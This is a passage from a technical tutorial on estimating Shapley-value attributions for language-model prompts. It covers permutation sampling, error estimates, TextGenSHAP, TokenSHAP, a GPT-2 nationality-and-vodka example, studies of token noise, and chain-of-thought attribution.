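Such rules about which units belong together let the library explain large language models with very few model runs, according to SHAP's introduction to the package. According to SHAP, the partition explainer often leaves credit on a whole span instead of dividing it among the words. That may be fine for an overview of a long article, but it doesn't show how much a single word contributed. Because of this behavior, the poor results for PartitionSHAP in the MExGen tests don't necessarily apply to Permutation SHAP.

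Selecting the permutation explainer may not be enough to get plain Shapley values for text. This explainer can also follow a clustering, in which case it computes Owen values, as in SHAP's demonstration on tabular data. Since the text masker has a clustering, the random orders will probably keep neighboring words together. SHAP's benchmark code does the same, shuffling features within the clustering tree if there is one and freely otherwise.

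A safer way is to describe each coalition as a row of zeros and ones, with 1 for a visible unit, and to do the masking oneself. To the library, the problem then looks like a small table without a clustering. This code uses the invented scores from the first version of the example:

```python
import numpy as np
import shap

log_prob = {
    (0, 0, 0): -12, (1, 0, 0): -11, (0, 1, 0): -9, (0, 0, 1): -12,
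    (1, 1, 0): -5, (1, 0, 1): -11, (0, 1, 1): -8, (1, 1, 1): -4,
}

def score(rows):
    return np.array([log_prob[tuple(int(x) for x in row)] for row in rows], dtype=float)

explainer = shap.PermutationExplainer(score, np.zeros((1, 3)), seed=0)
result = explainer(np.ones((1, 3)))
print(result.base_values, result.values)
```

The row of zeros is the fully masked prompt and the row of ones is the full prompt. The base value is −12 and the three SHAP values are 2.5, 5 and 0.5 for any seed. For a real model, `score` would build the masked prompt for each row, run the model on it and return the log-probability of the target. A custom `score` function also lets the user choose any units and masking method, instead of the text masker's tokens and ellipses.

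## Deciding how many model runs are enough

In a paired pass over $n$ units, the model processes $2n$ different inputs: the fully masked prompt, the full prompt, and $n-1$ partly masked prompts in each direction. The first two are the same in every pass, so a program that stores their scores needs at most $2 + 2m(n-1)$ runs for $m$ passes. Scoring every coalition would take $2^n$ runs.

| Units | One paired pass | Ten paired passes | All coalitions |
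|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 142 | 256 |
| 50 | 100 | 982 | about $10^{15}$ |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 19,982 | about $10^{301}$ |

With eight units, sampling saves little. Ten passes need at most 118 runs if the program stores every score, because some coalitions are bound to repeat: there are only eight ways to leave a single unit visible. Computing the exact values takes only 256 runs. With 1,000 units, ten passes take over half an hour at ten runs a second.

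The SHAP library's permutation explainer has a default limit of 500 runs per explanation, set by the argument `max_evals`. Each pass over $n$ units counts as $2n+1$ runs. The default therefore allows four passes over 50 units, and ten passes would need `max_evals=1010`. For eight units it allows 29 passes, which take more runs than the exact calculation. With 250 or more units, the limit is too low for even one pass, and the explainer stops with an error.

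### Estimating the error from the spread between passes

Let $d_{ik}$ be the average of the two changes that pass $k$ records for unit $i$. The estimate of the unit's value is the mean of these numbers, and their spread shows how far the mean is likely to be from the exact value:

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} d_{ik}, \qquad s_i^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(d_{ik}-\hat\phi_i\right)^2, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_i = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{m}}$$

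The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of passes, so halving it takes four times as many. Each pass takes more compute with a longer prompt, but a longer prompt needs more passes only if the results vary more from pass to pass.

The formula treats each pass as one observation because the two orders in a pass are not independent. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that the errors approach a normal distribution as the number of passes grows. In their four-feature example, the theoretical standard errors closely matched the spread over repeated trials, but the smallest sample they tried was 256 passes. Student's t distribution is safer with fewer than about 30 passes. For eight passes, it widens a 95% interval from ±1.96 to ±2.36 standard errors.

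How much the reverse order helps depends on the correlation between a unit's contributions in the two directions. In the formula for antithetic sampling, which Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, apply to random orders, the standard error after $m$ paired passes is

$$\mathrm{SE}_i = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_i^2\,(1+\rho_i)}{2m}}$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the unit's marginal contribution from one random order to another, and $\rho_i$ is the correlation between its contributions in an order and in the reverse. If a unit interacts with only one other, $\rho_i$ is −1 and the error is 0, which is the simplest case of the exact result for pairwise interactions. If $k$ words have an effect only when all $k$ are visible, the correlation is $-1/(k-1)$. For three words, that halves the variance compared with two independent orders.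 For ten words, it removes only a ninth of it.

Reversing an order can waste runs. Suppose a prompt has three negations and each one flips the answer, so the score goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and up to 1 again. The negation that comes first gets +1, and in the reversed order it comes last and gets +1 again. The correlation is +1, so the reversed order adds no information.

### A worked example and a stopping rule

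Suppose a 50-word complaint to a shop ends in "so I want a", and the target word is "refund". The table shows invented results, in log-probability, for four of the words after eight paired passes.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "want" | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 0.15 |
| "crushed" | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
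| "late" | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| "parcel" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.03 |

For "want", the squared deviations from the mean add up to 1.30. Dividing by 7 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.43, and dividing that by $\sqrt 8$ gives the standard error of 0.15. The 95% interval runs from about 3.6 to 4.4.

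That is still a rough value, but the ranking of "want" above the other three words was clear after one pass, since its lowest result is well above the highest result for any other word. "Crushed" and "late" are closer, and they tied in the first pass. Subtracting one from the other within each pass gives 0.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.9. The mean difference is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.14, so the 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.72 just excludes 0. Combining the two words' separate standard errors as if they were independent gives 0.18 and an interval that includes 0. For other pairs, the difference can be less certain than the separate errors suggest, because when two words share an interaction, one often gets more credit in passes where the other gets less.

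The R package kernelshap has a stopping rule that compares the largest standard error with the distance between the highest and lowest values:

$$\frac{\max_i \mathrm{SE}_i}{\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i} < \text{tolerance}$$

If "want" has both the highest value and the largest standard error of the 50 words, and the lowest value is 0, the ratio is 0.15/4.0, or about 0.04. With a tolerance of 0.05, the program would stop here, after 786 runs. A tolerance of 0.01 would take about 116 passes, or 11,370 runs, which is hard to justify if you only want to know which words mattered most.

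The standard error of a single unit can be misleading. When ten words have an effect only together, each paired pass credits just two of them, so a given word has an 11% chance of getting 0 in all of the first ten passes, which makes its standard error 0. Some of the other nine words will vary widely in those passes, so a stopping rule based on the largest standard error will continue sampling. Setting a minimum number of passes is also a sensible precaution.

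The spread also misses the noise in stored responses, since an unrepresentative response to the full prompt enters every pass in the same way.

### When a rough ranking is good enough

In *TextGenSHAP*, Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly sampled values become useful for ranking. They took passages that a search system had retrieved for a question, ranked them by influence on a language model's answer, and checked how close the relevant passages came to the top. They measured this by the area under the recall curve, which is higher for better rankings.

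| Dataset | Search system alone | 3 orders | 10 orders | 30 orders | 100 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84.23 | 86.01 | 87.50 | 88.31 | 88.53 |
| MIRACL | 80.18 | 69.58 | 74.52 | 76.71 | 77.33 |

On Natural Questions, ten orders gave three quarters of the improvement that 100 orders gave, and 30 orders gave 95%. Extra orders also helped on MIRACL, but the ranking stayed worse than the search system's own. Enouen and colleagues attribute this to MIRACL's labels, which cover only ten passages per question. Whatever the cause, the small gain from 30 to 100 orders suggests that sampling error wasn't the main problem by then and that more runs would not have solved it.

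### Choosing the orders instead of drawing them at random

Random orders can be similar by chance, and near-duplicates add little information. Mitchell and colleagues tested whether choosing the orders more carefully lowers the error. They used six tabular datasets with 8 to 107 features, and decision-tree models for which they could compute exact values. Of the five existing schemes they tried, paired orders had the lowest error in every experiment.

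They then compared paired orders with four new schemes. Kernel herding and sequential Bayesian quadrature choose orders that differ from those already chosen, measuring difference by the number of pairs of units that two orders put in opposite sequence. The orthogonal scheme treats orders as directions in space and picks a set at right angles to one another, together with their opposites. This gives $2(n-1)$ well-separated orders instead of the two in a pair. The Sobol scheme replaces random points with a standard sequence of evenly spread ones.

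The orthogonal scheme did about as well as paired orders for small samples and better on all six datasets as the samples grew. Sobol did worse than paired orders on four of the six. Herding and Bayesian quadrature did well with 8 or 10 features but worse than paired orders with 90 or 107. But for an image classifier with 256 tiles as units, Sobol had the lowest estimated error on all eight images, and the other new schemes hardly improved on paired orders.

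Mitchell and colleagues also computed a discrepancy for each set of orders, which measures how unevenly the set covers all the possible orders. The error is at most the discrepancy times a number that depends on how much a unit's contribution varies between orders, so a lower discrepancy puts a lower limit on the error.

| Units | Orders | Paired | Orthogonal | Sobol | Herding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
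| 10 | 100 | 0.084 | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.273 | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.280 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.084 |

For a prompt with 200 units, the choice of scheme barely matters at the number of orders most people can run. A full orthogonal set would take 398 orders, so paired random orders are a reasonable default. The orthogonal scheme is worth trying with around 50 units and 100 orders. These are extrapolations, because the study left out language, where Shapley values are hard to compute and interpret.

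Generating the orders takes almost no time with the simpler schemes. For one image and 100 orders, the 25,700 model runs took about 40 seconds. Sobol generated the orders in 0.05 seconds, and Bayesian quadrature took about 6 seconds.

### Kernel SHAP at the same number of runs

Kernel SHAP's weighted regression minimizes

$$\sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subsetneq N} \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} \left( v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \right)^2$$

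subject to the values adding up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. With eight units, a coalition of one or seven units has 20 times the weight of a coalition of four. If the sum covers every coalition, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. In practice, the program samples coalitions according to these weights, usually together with their complements, and fits the values to the sample.

Mayer and Wüthrich compared paired Kernel SHAP with paired permutations on a score in which each feature multiplies the result by a fixed factor. With four features, the two methods had similar errors. With ten, permutations had clearly smaller errors for the same number of samples, but each permutation sample took 20 model runs and each kernel sample took two. When they adjusted for this difference, Kernel SHAP had smaller errors.

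So they prefer permutations for additive recovery, not for accuracy per run. A likely reason for Kernel SHAP's advantage is that every score in the regression helps determine all the values, whereas each score in a permutation affects only the two units revealed just before and just after it. The example doesn't settle the question for text. Taking the logarithm of that score would remove all the interactions and make both methods exact. Kernel SHAP also needs at least $n-1$ suitable pairs of coalitions before its solution is unique, so the minimum number of model runs is about the same as for one paired pass.

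### Sharing work between runs

Drawing an order determines all the coalitions in the pass, so a program can then send them to the model in batches. This saves time, though the amount of computation stays the same. If masking deletes words, the inputs differ in length, and the shorter ones need padding that is hidden from the model.

GPT-style models can also reuse computation when inputs begin with the same tokens. Their intermediate results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two inputs with the same first 600 tokens can share the results for those 600. For example, a long system prompt that stays visible in every run can be processed just once.

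The model can reuse some computation in the maskable part too. With placeholders of the same length as the words they replace, each step of an order changes one unit, and the model has to recompute only that unit and everything after it. A complete order changes every unit once, so for units of equal length the model processes $n(n+1)/2$ units of text instead of $n^2$, in any order. For 50 units, that means 1,275 instead of 2,500. But each step builds on the one before, so the program can no longer put a whole order into one batch, although it can run several orders side by side.

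Scoring many output tokens at once saves far more runs. One run of a GPT-style model gives a probability for every token in the text, each based only on the tokens before it, so with teacher forcing, one run per coalition scores the entire response. For the Krusty Krab prompt, ten passes take 142 runs and fill the whole table of 48 values, while explaining the six output tokens separately would take 852 runs.

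This still works if the generated words are maskable themselves. Suppose someone wants to explain every token of a 50-token text by all the tokens before it. They can shuffle the first 49 tokens and unmask them in that order, recording the scores of all the later targets at each step:

- When token 30 becomes visible, the scores of tokens 2 to 30 don't change, because the model computes them from earlier positions. Token 30 automatically gets a value of 0 for those targets.
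- For token 20 as the target, only the first 19 tokens matter. A random order of all 49 leaves those 19 in a random order as well, so the estimates are valid.

A paired pass over the 49 tokens costs 98 runs. Separate passes for the 49 targets would cost 2,450.

The masking must not let later words influence earlier ones. Replacements from RoBERTa break this rule because RoBERTa fills a gap using the words on both sides of it. Models such as T5 and BART process the whole prompt in both directions, so one run can score all the tokens of the response but not those of the prompt. The errors for different targets are related because all the targets share the same permutations.

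### How TextGenSHAP gets from hours to minutes

TextGenSHAP explains short answers that a model generates from long documents. Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2024) timed the published version on a single A100 GPU, with ten documents and 100 sampled orders per question.

| Model | Plain sampling | With a hierarchy | With a hierarchy and speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | 20.3 hours | 1.96 hours | 1.10 hours |
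| T5-large | 12.3 hours | 48.9 minutes | 10.0 minutes |

The hierarchy accounts for most of the gain. The program first computes values for whole passages, then for the sentences in the important passages, and finally for the words in the important sentences. The figures above use a 30% importance threshold at both levels. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the final times to 4.19 hours and 34.5 minutes. As with MExGen's coarse-to-fine units, the program never computes word-level values for a passage that falls below the threshold.

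Speculative decoding saves time because many masked prompts lead to the same few answers. When the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, the model might generate "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" for most coalitions and "Marie Curie" for others. The program keeps all the answers so far in a tree and checks them against each new masked prompt in a single decoder run. If the model's answer is in the tree, the model doesn't have to generate it again. Otherwise the model generates its answer token by token, and the program adds it to the tree. Speculative decoding doesn't change the results, but it saves no time when the target is fixed, because teacher forcing doesn't generate any text.

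Fusion-in-Decoder, a version of T5, allows another shortcut for whole documents. It encodes each passage separately, so the program can encode them all once and then vary only which ones it passes to the decoder. With 100 coalitions decoded at a time, this took 8.51 seconds, compared with 5.25 minutes without the shortcuts. This shortcut doesn't work for GPT-style models, because how they process each passage depends on the passages before it.

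TextGenSHAP also departs from plain Shapley values. Its hierarchy restricts the orders in which inputs are revealed, as Owen values do, and its score counts only increases in the probability of an answer. If revealing a passage raises an answer's probability by 0.5 in half of the cases and lowers it by 0.5 in the other half, the passage's Shapley value is 0, but TextGenSHAP gives it 0.25. The values therefore need not add up to the change in the score. Part of the speed-up from 20.3 hours to 1.10 hours comes from this change in what is computed, so the two times are for different quantities.

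### The partition explainer and TokenSHAP

The SHAP library's partition explainer computes Owen values by splitting the text again and again. For two halves $L$ and $R$, the left half gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(L) - v(\emptyset)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(L \cup R) - v(R)\right]$$

and the right half gets the rest. The explainer then splits each half in the same way, once with the other half masked and once with it visible, and averages the results. In the second version of the Paris example, the pair "capital" and "France" gets the average of 7 and 11, which is 9. Splitting the pair gives "capital" 2.5 with "is" masked and 4 with "is" visible, and the average of these is its Owen value of 3.25.

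If the tree splits evenly, eight units take 44 runs and 64 units take 2,732, so the number of runs grows with the square of the length. The explainer splits the groups with the largest effects first. When it reaches its run limit, it divides each unsplit group's effect evenly among the units in that group. If it had stopped after the first split in the Paris example, both words would have received 4.5.

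Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, use a simpler estimate. They generate a response for each sampled coalition and measure its similarity to the original response by the words the two have in common. A token's value is the average similarity over the coalitions that include it minus the average over those that don't, and they then normalize the values. The Shapley weights don't appear anywhere in this procedure. If every coalition is equally likely to be in the sample, the difference of averages, before normalization, estimates

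$$\frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} v(S \cup \{i\}) - \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} v(S) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

This is the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power that gives every coalition the same weight. It equals the Shapley value if units interact only in pairs. But with ten copies of an invoice total, each copy has a Banzhaf value of 1/512 and a Shapley value of 1/10. The Banzhaf value is much smaller because only 1 in 512 equally weighted coalitions contains none of the other nine copies.

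The Banzhaf value is a reasonable choice in itself because it puts less weight on nearly empty prompts, which look least like ordinary text. In the Natural Questions test, Enouen and colleagues also tried a variant that leaves each passage visible with 10% probability. It scored 87.53 with a sample size of three, compared with 86.01 for the Shapley version.

TokenSHAP's actual sample isn't uniform, because it always includes every input with exactly one token missing. If the sample contains nothing else, the result is leave-one-out in another form:

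$$\phi_i = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(L_i - \bar L\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the drop in similarity when token $i$ alone is missing, and $\bar L$ is the average drop. The published pseudocode would never draw any other coalitions, because it takes the smaller of two numbers where the description specifies the larger. This is presumably a misprint.

The earlier example of one indispensable instruction and two copies of a number shows how far the estimators differ, before any normalization:

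| Estimator | Instruction | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP or Kernel SHAP, with enough runs | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Partition explainer, the two copies grouped | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Partition explainer, instruction and first copy grouped | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| TokenSHAP's difference, all coalitions | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| TokenSHAP's difference, one unit missing at a time | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

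More runs bring an estimator closer to its own row of the table, not to the first row.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt report that accuracy improved once the sample covered at least 40% of all coalitions. Reaching 40% takes about 100 runs for eight tokens and about 420,000 for 20 tokens, while ten paired passes over 20 tokens take 382 runs. They don't give the formula they used for the "true" values in this comparison. If it was the same difference of averages, their benchmark was also the Banzhaf value. In another test, they inserted random words into prompts and compared the average importance of the original and inserted words. The averages differed by 0.033 with TokenSHAP and by 0.017 with random scores, which should show almost no difference.

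## Reading what the values show about the prefix

An example in SHAP's documentation measures how strongly GPT-2 connects various nationalities with vodka. The input is "I know many people who are Russian." and the target is "vodka" in the fixed output "They love their vodka!" SHAP masks only the eight input tokens, and "They love their" stays visible in every run.

With the whole input masked, the log-odds of "vodka" are −9.297. With the full input, they are −6.915.

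| Token | I | know | many | people | who | are | Russian | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.036 | −0.013 | −0.132 | 0.021 | −0.062 | −0.164 | 2.648 | 0.050 |

The values add up to 2.384, and the score rose by 2.382. Rounding explains the difference.

Log-odds are easier to grasp as odds. A score of $s$ means odds of $e^s$, so a value of $\phi$ multiplies the odds by $e^\phi$:

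$$e^{-9.297} \times e^{2.648} \times e^{-0.266} = e^{-6.915}$$

With the input masked, the odds of "vodka" are about 1 to 10,900. "Russian" multiplies them by 14, and the other seven tokens together multiply them by 0.77. The full sentence therefore gives odds of about 1 to 1,010, or a probability of only 0.1%. A large value means that the score changed a lot, but the word can still be unlikely. The factor of 14 is a geometric mean over contexts, so the effect in any one context may be larger or smaller.

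### The algorithm behind these numbers

The values almost certainly come from the partition explainer, SHAP's default for text, not from Permutation SHAP. They are therefore Owen values, although a contributor to SHAP's code argues that they should be called "Winter values" when the groups are nested. Their signs and sizes mean the same as those of Shapley values, but the total may be divided differently among the tokens.

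### Comparing nationalities

The example repeats the calculation with seven other nationalities in place of "Russian".

| Nationality | Its value for "vodka" | Factor on the odds | Sum of the other seven values | Full score | Odds of "vodka" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 2.648 | 14.1 | −0.27 | −6.92 | 1 to 1,010 |
| Italian | 0.779 | 2.2 | −0.82 | −9.34 | 1 to 11,400 |
| German | 0.726 | 2.1 | −0.91 | −9.48 | 1 to 13,100 |
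| Greek | 0.162 | 1.2 | −0.80 | −9.94 | 1 to 20,700 |
| Spanish | −0.028 | 0.97 | −0.92 | −10.25 | 1 to 28,200 |
| Australian | −0.393 | 0.68 | −1.50 | −11.19 | 1 to 72,600 |
| American | −0.519 | 0.60 | −1.51 | −11.33 | 1 to 83,300 |
| Indian | −0.666 | 0.51 | −1.20 | −11.16 | 1 to 70,500 |

All eight sentences have the same base value because they are identical once everything is masked. "Italian" has a positive value, but "vodka" is still slightly less likely after the sentence about Italians than after the masked input, because the other seven tokens together lower its likelihood slightly more than "Italian" raises it.

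The values of "Russian" and "American" differ by 3.17, a factor of 24 in the odds, but the full scores differ by 4.41, a factor of 83. The remaining 1.25 comes from the tokens that the two sentences share. "People" falls from 0.02 to −0.43, "are" from −0.16 to −0.51 and "many" from −0.13 to −0.37. These tokens interact with the nationality, so SHAP assigns them part of its effect.

Swapping the word and comparing the full scores is therefore enough to measure how much the nationality matters, and it takes two model runs and no Shapley values. The two measures can also rank nationalities differently. "Indian" has the lowest Shapley value, but "American" has the lowest full score.

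### GPT-2's associations and real people

In this sentence, GPT-2 links "Russian" to "vodka" far more strongly than it links any of the other seven nationalities to it. GPT-2 learned to predict web text, whether or not the text was true, and jokes and stereotypes about Russians and vodka are common there. The example ends with "Russians love their vodka, dont they?", but the values don't measure what Russians drink. Likewise, the −0.519 for "American" means only that "vodka" is less likely after "American" than after the placeholder, on average over the contexts.

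The numbers also don't show exactly what GPT-2 has learned. "Italian" and "German" may raise the scores of all alcoholic drinks, or of anything people might be said to love. Explaining the difference between the scores of "vodka" and "wine" would help separate these possibilities. A serious test for bias would also need many different sentences, since the ranking of the nationalities could change with the wording.

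### Sign, size and values near zero

The sign of a value shows whether a token raised or lowered the score on average over the coalitions. The token's effect in the full prompt can differ from this average. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) quantifies the difference.

Mohammadi asks language models to choose between two flights. Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, while Flight B costs $350 and takes two. The score is the log-odds of answering "A" rather than "B", so a positive value favors Flight A. The prompt has 49 units, mostly words, and an underscore replaces each masked word. The values below are for Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta.

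| Unit | Shapley value | Change when added to the masked prompt | Change when added last |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" (Flight A) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" (Flight A) | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| "$350" (Flight B) | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" (Flight B) | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "B." (end of the instruction) | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |

In the full prompt, the high price of Flight B pushes the answer towards "A" by 1.50, as expected. Its Shapley value is −0.03, with a standard error of 0.02, so even its sign is uncertain. The Shapley value also averages over prompts in which most words are underscores, where "$350" isn't attached to any flight. A value of −0.03 therefore doesn't mean that the model ignored the price.

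A value near zero can also hide effects that cancel. Mohammadi found a clear case when testing small edits to the question. Putting both flights on one line raised the score by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered it by 0.38 when it came after nine others. The edit's Shapley value was −0.08.

For this reason, Mohammadi reports three numbers for every unit: its Shapley value and its effects when added alone and when added last. The two effects add very little computation, since each needs only one model run. If all three numbers are close to zero, the unit probably has little effect, although it could still matter in coalitions of intermediate size.

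### Comparing values across targets and prompts

Each input token has a separate value for each target. "Russian" gets 2.648 for "vodka" but −0.488 for "They", −0.089 for "love", −0.024 for "their" and 0.183 for the exclamation mark. "Spanish" has almost no effect on "vodka" but gets −1.015 for "They".

The values are all in log-odds, but equal values can mean very different changes in probability. When the input is masked, "Their" has a probability of about 2.5%. The value of "Many" for "Their" is 0.297, which alone would raise that probability to 3.3%, an increase of 0.8 percentage points. The value of "Russian" for "vodka" is nine times as large, but "vodka" starts at 0.009%, so the increase is only 0.12 points. Which effect is larger depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or as a change in how often the word appears.

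Values are harder to compare across prompts, because a different prompt usually has a different base value and a different number of units, and its units interact differently. Dividing each value by the total does not solve this, since the total can be close to zero when positive and negative values cancel.

Mohammadi instead adds up absolute values. The attribute share is the fraction of all credit, regardless of sign, that goes to the prices and travel times:

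$$q = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i \in N} |\phi_i|}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of units that hold a price or a travel time. This share avoids the cancellation problem, but it depends heavily on the choice of units. For Qwen 3.8 27B on the same 16 flight questions, the median share was 19.1% with 49 units, 40.8% with ten longer phrases as units, and 64.7% when everything except the prices and times formed a single unit.

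Values are easiest to compare when the model, target, score, units and base value are all the same, as in the vodka example. Even then, interactions can move credit to other words.

### Token noise

Market researchers use language models to simulate customers, and in a working paper dating from March 2024, Mohammadi wanted to know how much a simulated choice depends on the products. "Token noise" is an answer's dependence on text that leaves the products unchanged. The paper's current version tests four recent open-weight models: Qwen 3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B. It computes the word-level values by true permutation sampling, with 1,000 random orders, or up to 50,000 model runs, per prompt.

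Some of this noise is invisible to a reader. When Mohammadi inserted four zero-width spaces after the flight question, Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531. Five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi picked these two cases for illustration, but for three of the four models, the score on all 16 flight questions changed with at least one of the tested numbers of blank lines. Repeating the same prompt can't reveal the problem, because the probabilities change only when the text does.

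In Muse Glimmer's answer to the flight question, the prices and travel times received 11.2% of the credit. The most influential unit was the "B." at the end of "Answer with a single letter, A or B." Each model's median attribute share over the 16 flight questions ranged from 8.6% for Muse Glimmer to 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B.

The models do use the prices and times, even though these shares look small. Prices and times make up only four of the 49 units, so they would get 8.2% if every unit received equal credit. On the ten questions where one flight was at least as good on both price and time and better on one, every model gave the better flight a probability above 0.9. The prices and times affect the answer only in combination with the question, the labels and the instruction, so those units also receive part of the credit.

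A second analysis gives stronger evidence of token noise, because it masks nothing. Its units are ten harmless edits, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at", and a $150 change in Flight A's price. Every coalition is a complete, readable question, and Mohammadi scored all 2,048 of them, so the values are exact. For Qwen 3.8 27B and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the flight questions, while for the two Gemma models, the price change received more on three quarters of them. The edits' combined credit is a sum of absolute values, which favors them somewhat because two edits that push in opposite directions both count in full.

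The same ten edits show how unreliable a finding from a single wording can be. Adding "only" before "$200" should make the price seem lower, and in the original question it raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing that flight. Mohammadi then tried "only" in all 1,024 combinations of the edits. It raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248.

An input can also have a large effect while receiving little credit. Without a description of the customer, Gemma 4 12B chose the cheaper flight with a probability of 0.915. Adding the sentence "You are a consumer." lowered this to 0.562, a drop of 2.1 in log-odds, but the sentence received only about 1% of the credit. The share of the question's credit that went to prices and times rose from 21% to 34%. Mohammadi concludes that a description changes how the model responds to the rest of the prompt. A low value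 for an instruction in a system prompt is therefore not evidence that the instruction has little effect. Removing the instruction and running the model again is a better test.

### Numbers in a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer. It becomes part of the prefix for every later token, so one can measure how much those tokens depend on it. Leo Gao did this in 2023 in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, using OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

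Gao started with a simpler experiment on school mathematics problems. After a model reached a correct answer, he changed one random number in its working by up to 3, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. GPT-4 still reached the correct answer 68% of the time and GPT-3.5 33% of the time, whereas a model that strictly followed its written steps would have carried the error through to a wrong answer. On problems that GPT-4 could solve only by writing out its working, it still reached the correct answer 65% of the time. Each setting covered 100 problems.

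Gao then computed Shapley values to trace which numbers influenced which. He treated each number in one worked solution as a unit, replaced removed numbers with underscores, and used the log-probability of each later number as the score. There were few enough units to score every combination, so he didn't need to sample permutations, and he reduced the computation by reusing each run for all the later numbers. Some of the results look like ordinary arithmetic. For instance, the 3 in "23 − 20 = 3" depended heavily on the 23 and the 20 just before it.

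For each number, Gao set negative values to 0 and scaled the rest to add up to 1. He then used the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, to measure how widely the credit was spread, where $p_i$ is the share of source $i$. The entropy is 0 if one source gets all the credit and $\ln k$ if $k$ sources share it equally.

| Model | Mean entropy | Equivalent number of equal sources |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 0.796 | 2.2 |
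| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 0.967 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | 1.133 | 3.1 |

In this sample, the more capable models drew on more sources. That fits the first experiment, since a model that combines several sources can tolerate an error in one of them. But the comparison uses only one text. The scaling also hides how much the numbers mattered, since two sources with values of 0.01 each give the same entropy as two with values of 5 each. Gao described the analysis as less rigorous than he would have liked.

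In a reply to the post, one reader suggested another explanation, that the model treats a wrong number as a typo and continues as if the expected number were there, much as people do when they read. Gao had listed typo correction as a possible cause, along with reasoning that doesn't appear in the text. Replacing numbers with underscores doesn't rule out typo correction, because a model can often infer a hidden number from the ones around it. For example, hiding the 3 in "23 − 20 = _" has little effect because the first two numbers determine it.

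Another reader distinguished copying from calculating. If a model writes a number and later repeats it, an error in the copy may not matter because the original is still there. In "3 + 6 = 9", for example, the 9 seemed to depend more on an earlier 3 than on the number right before it. The reader proposed measuring only the results of calculations, or replacing a number and all its later copies with a letter such as X. Hiding all the copies together is the better test because the model can't then recover the number from another copy. A third reader objected that Shapley values allow any order while language has a fixed one, but this objection confuses the order in which tokens are unmasked with the order of the words.

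Gao concluded that it is a mistake to trust written reasoning naively, but that his results were not strong evidence of a problem that would be hard to fix. He also warned that the SHAP values may not match how information flows inside the model and would not be enough to expose a deceptive model.

### Interactions by position, idiom and grammar

Words that interact share credit, so it helps to know which words those are likely to be. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured interactions between pairs of tokens in GPT-2 and BERT, using passages of up to 50 tokens from Wikipedia. For tokens $A$ and $B$, they computed

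$$I_{AB} = \frac{\lVert f - f_{-A} - f_{-B} + f_{-AB} \rVert}{\lVert f \rVert}$$

where $f$ is the model's list of probabilities for the full text, and the subscripts name the tokens that padding has replaced. For a single probability, the earlier "umbrella" example gives 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.27. Dividing by 0.40 gives an interaction of 0.68.

The measure needs only four model outputs per pair and involves no permutations. All the other tokens stay visible, so it describes interactions in nearly complete text, whereas Permutation SHAP averages over every level of masking. The measure also depends on the output scale. The interaction in the "umbrella" example disappears in log-probability, and some of the measured interactions might too.

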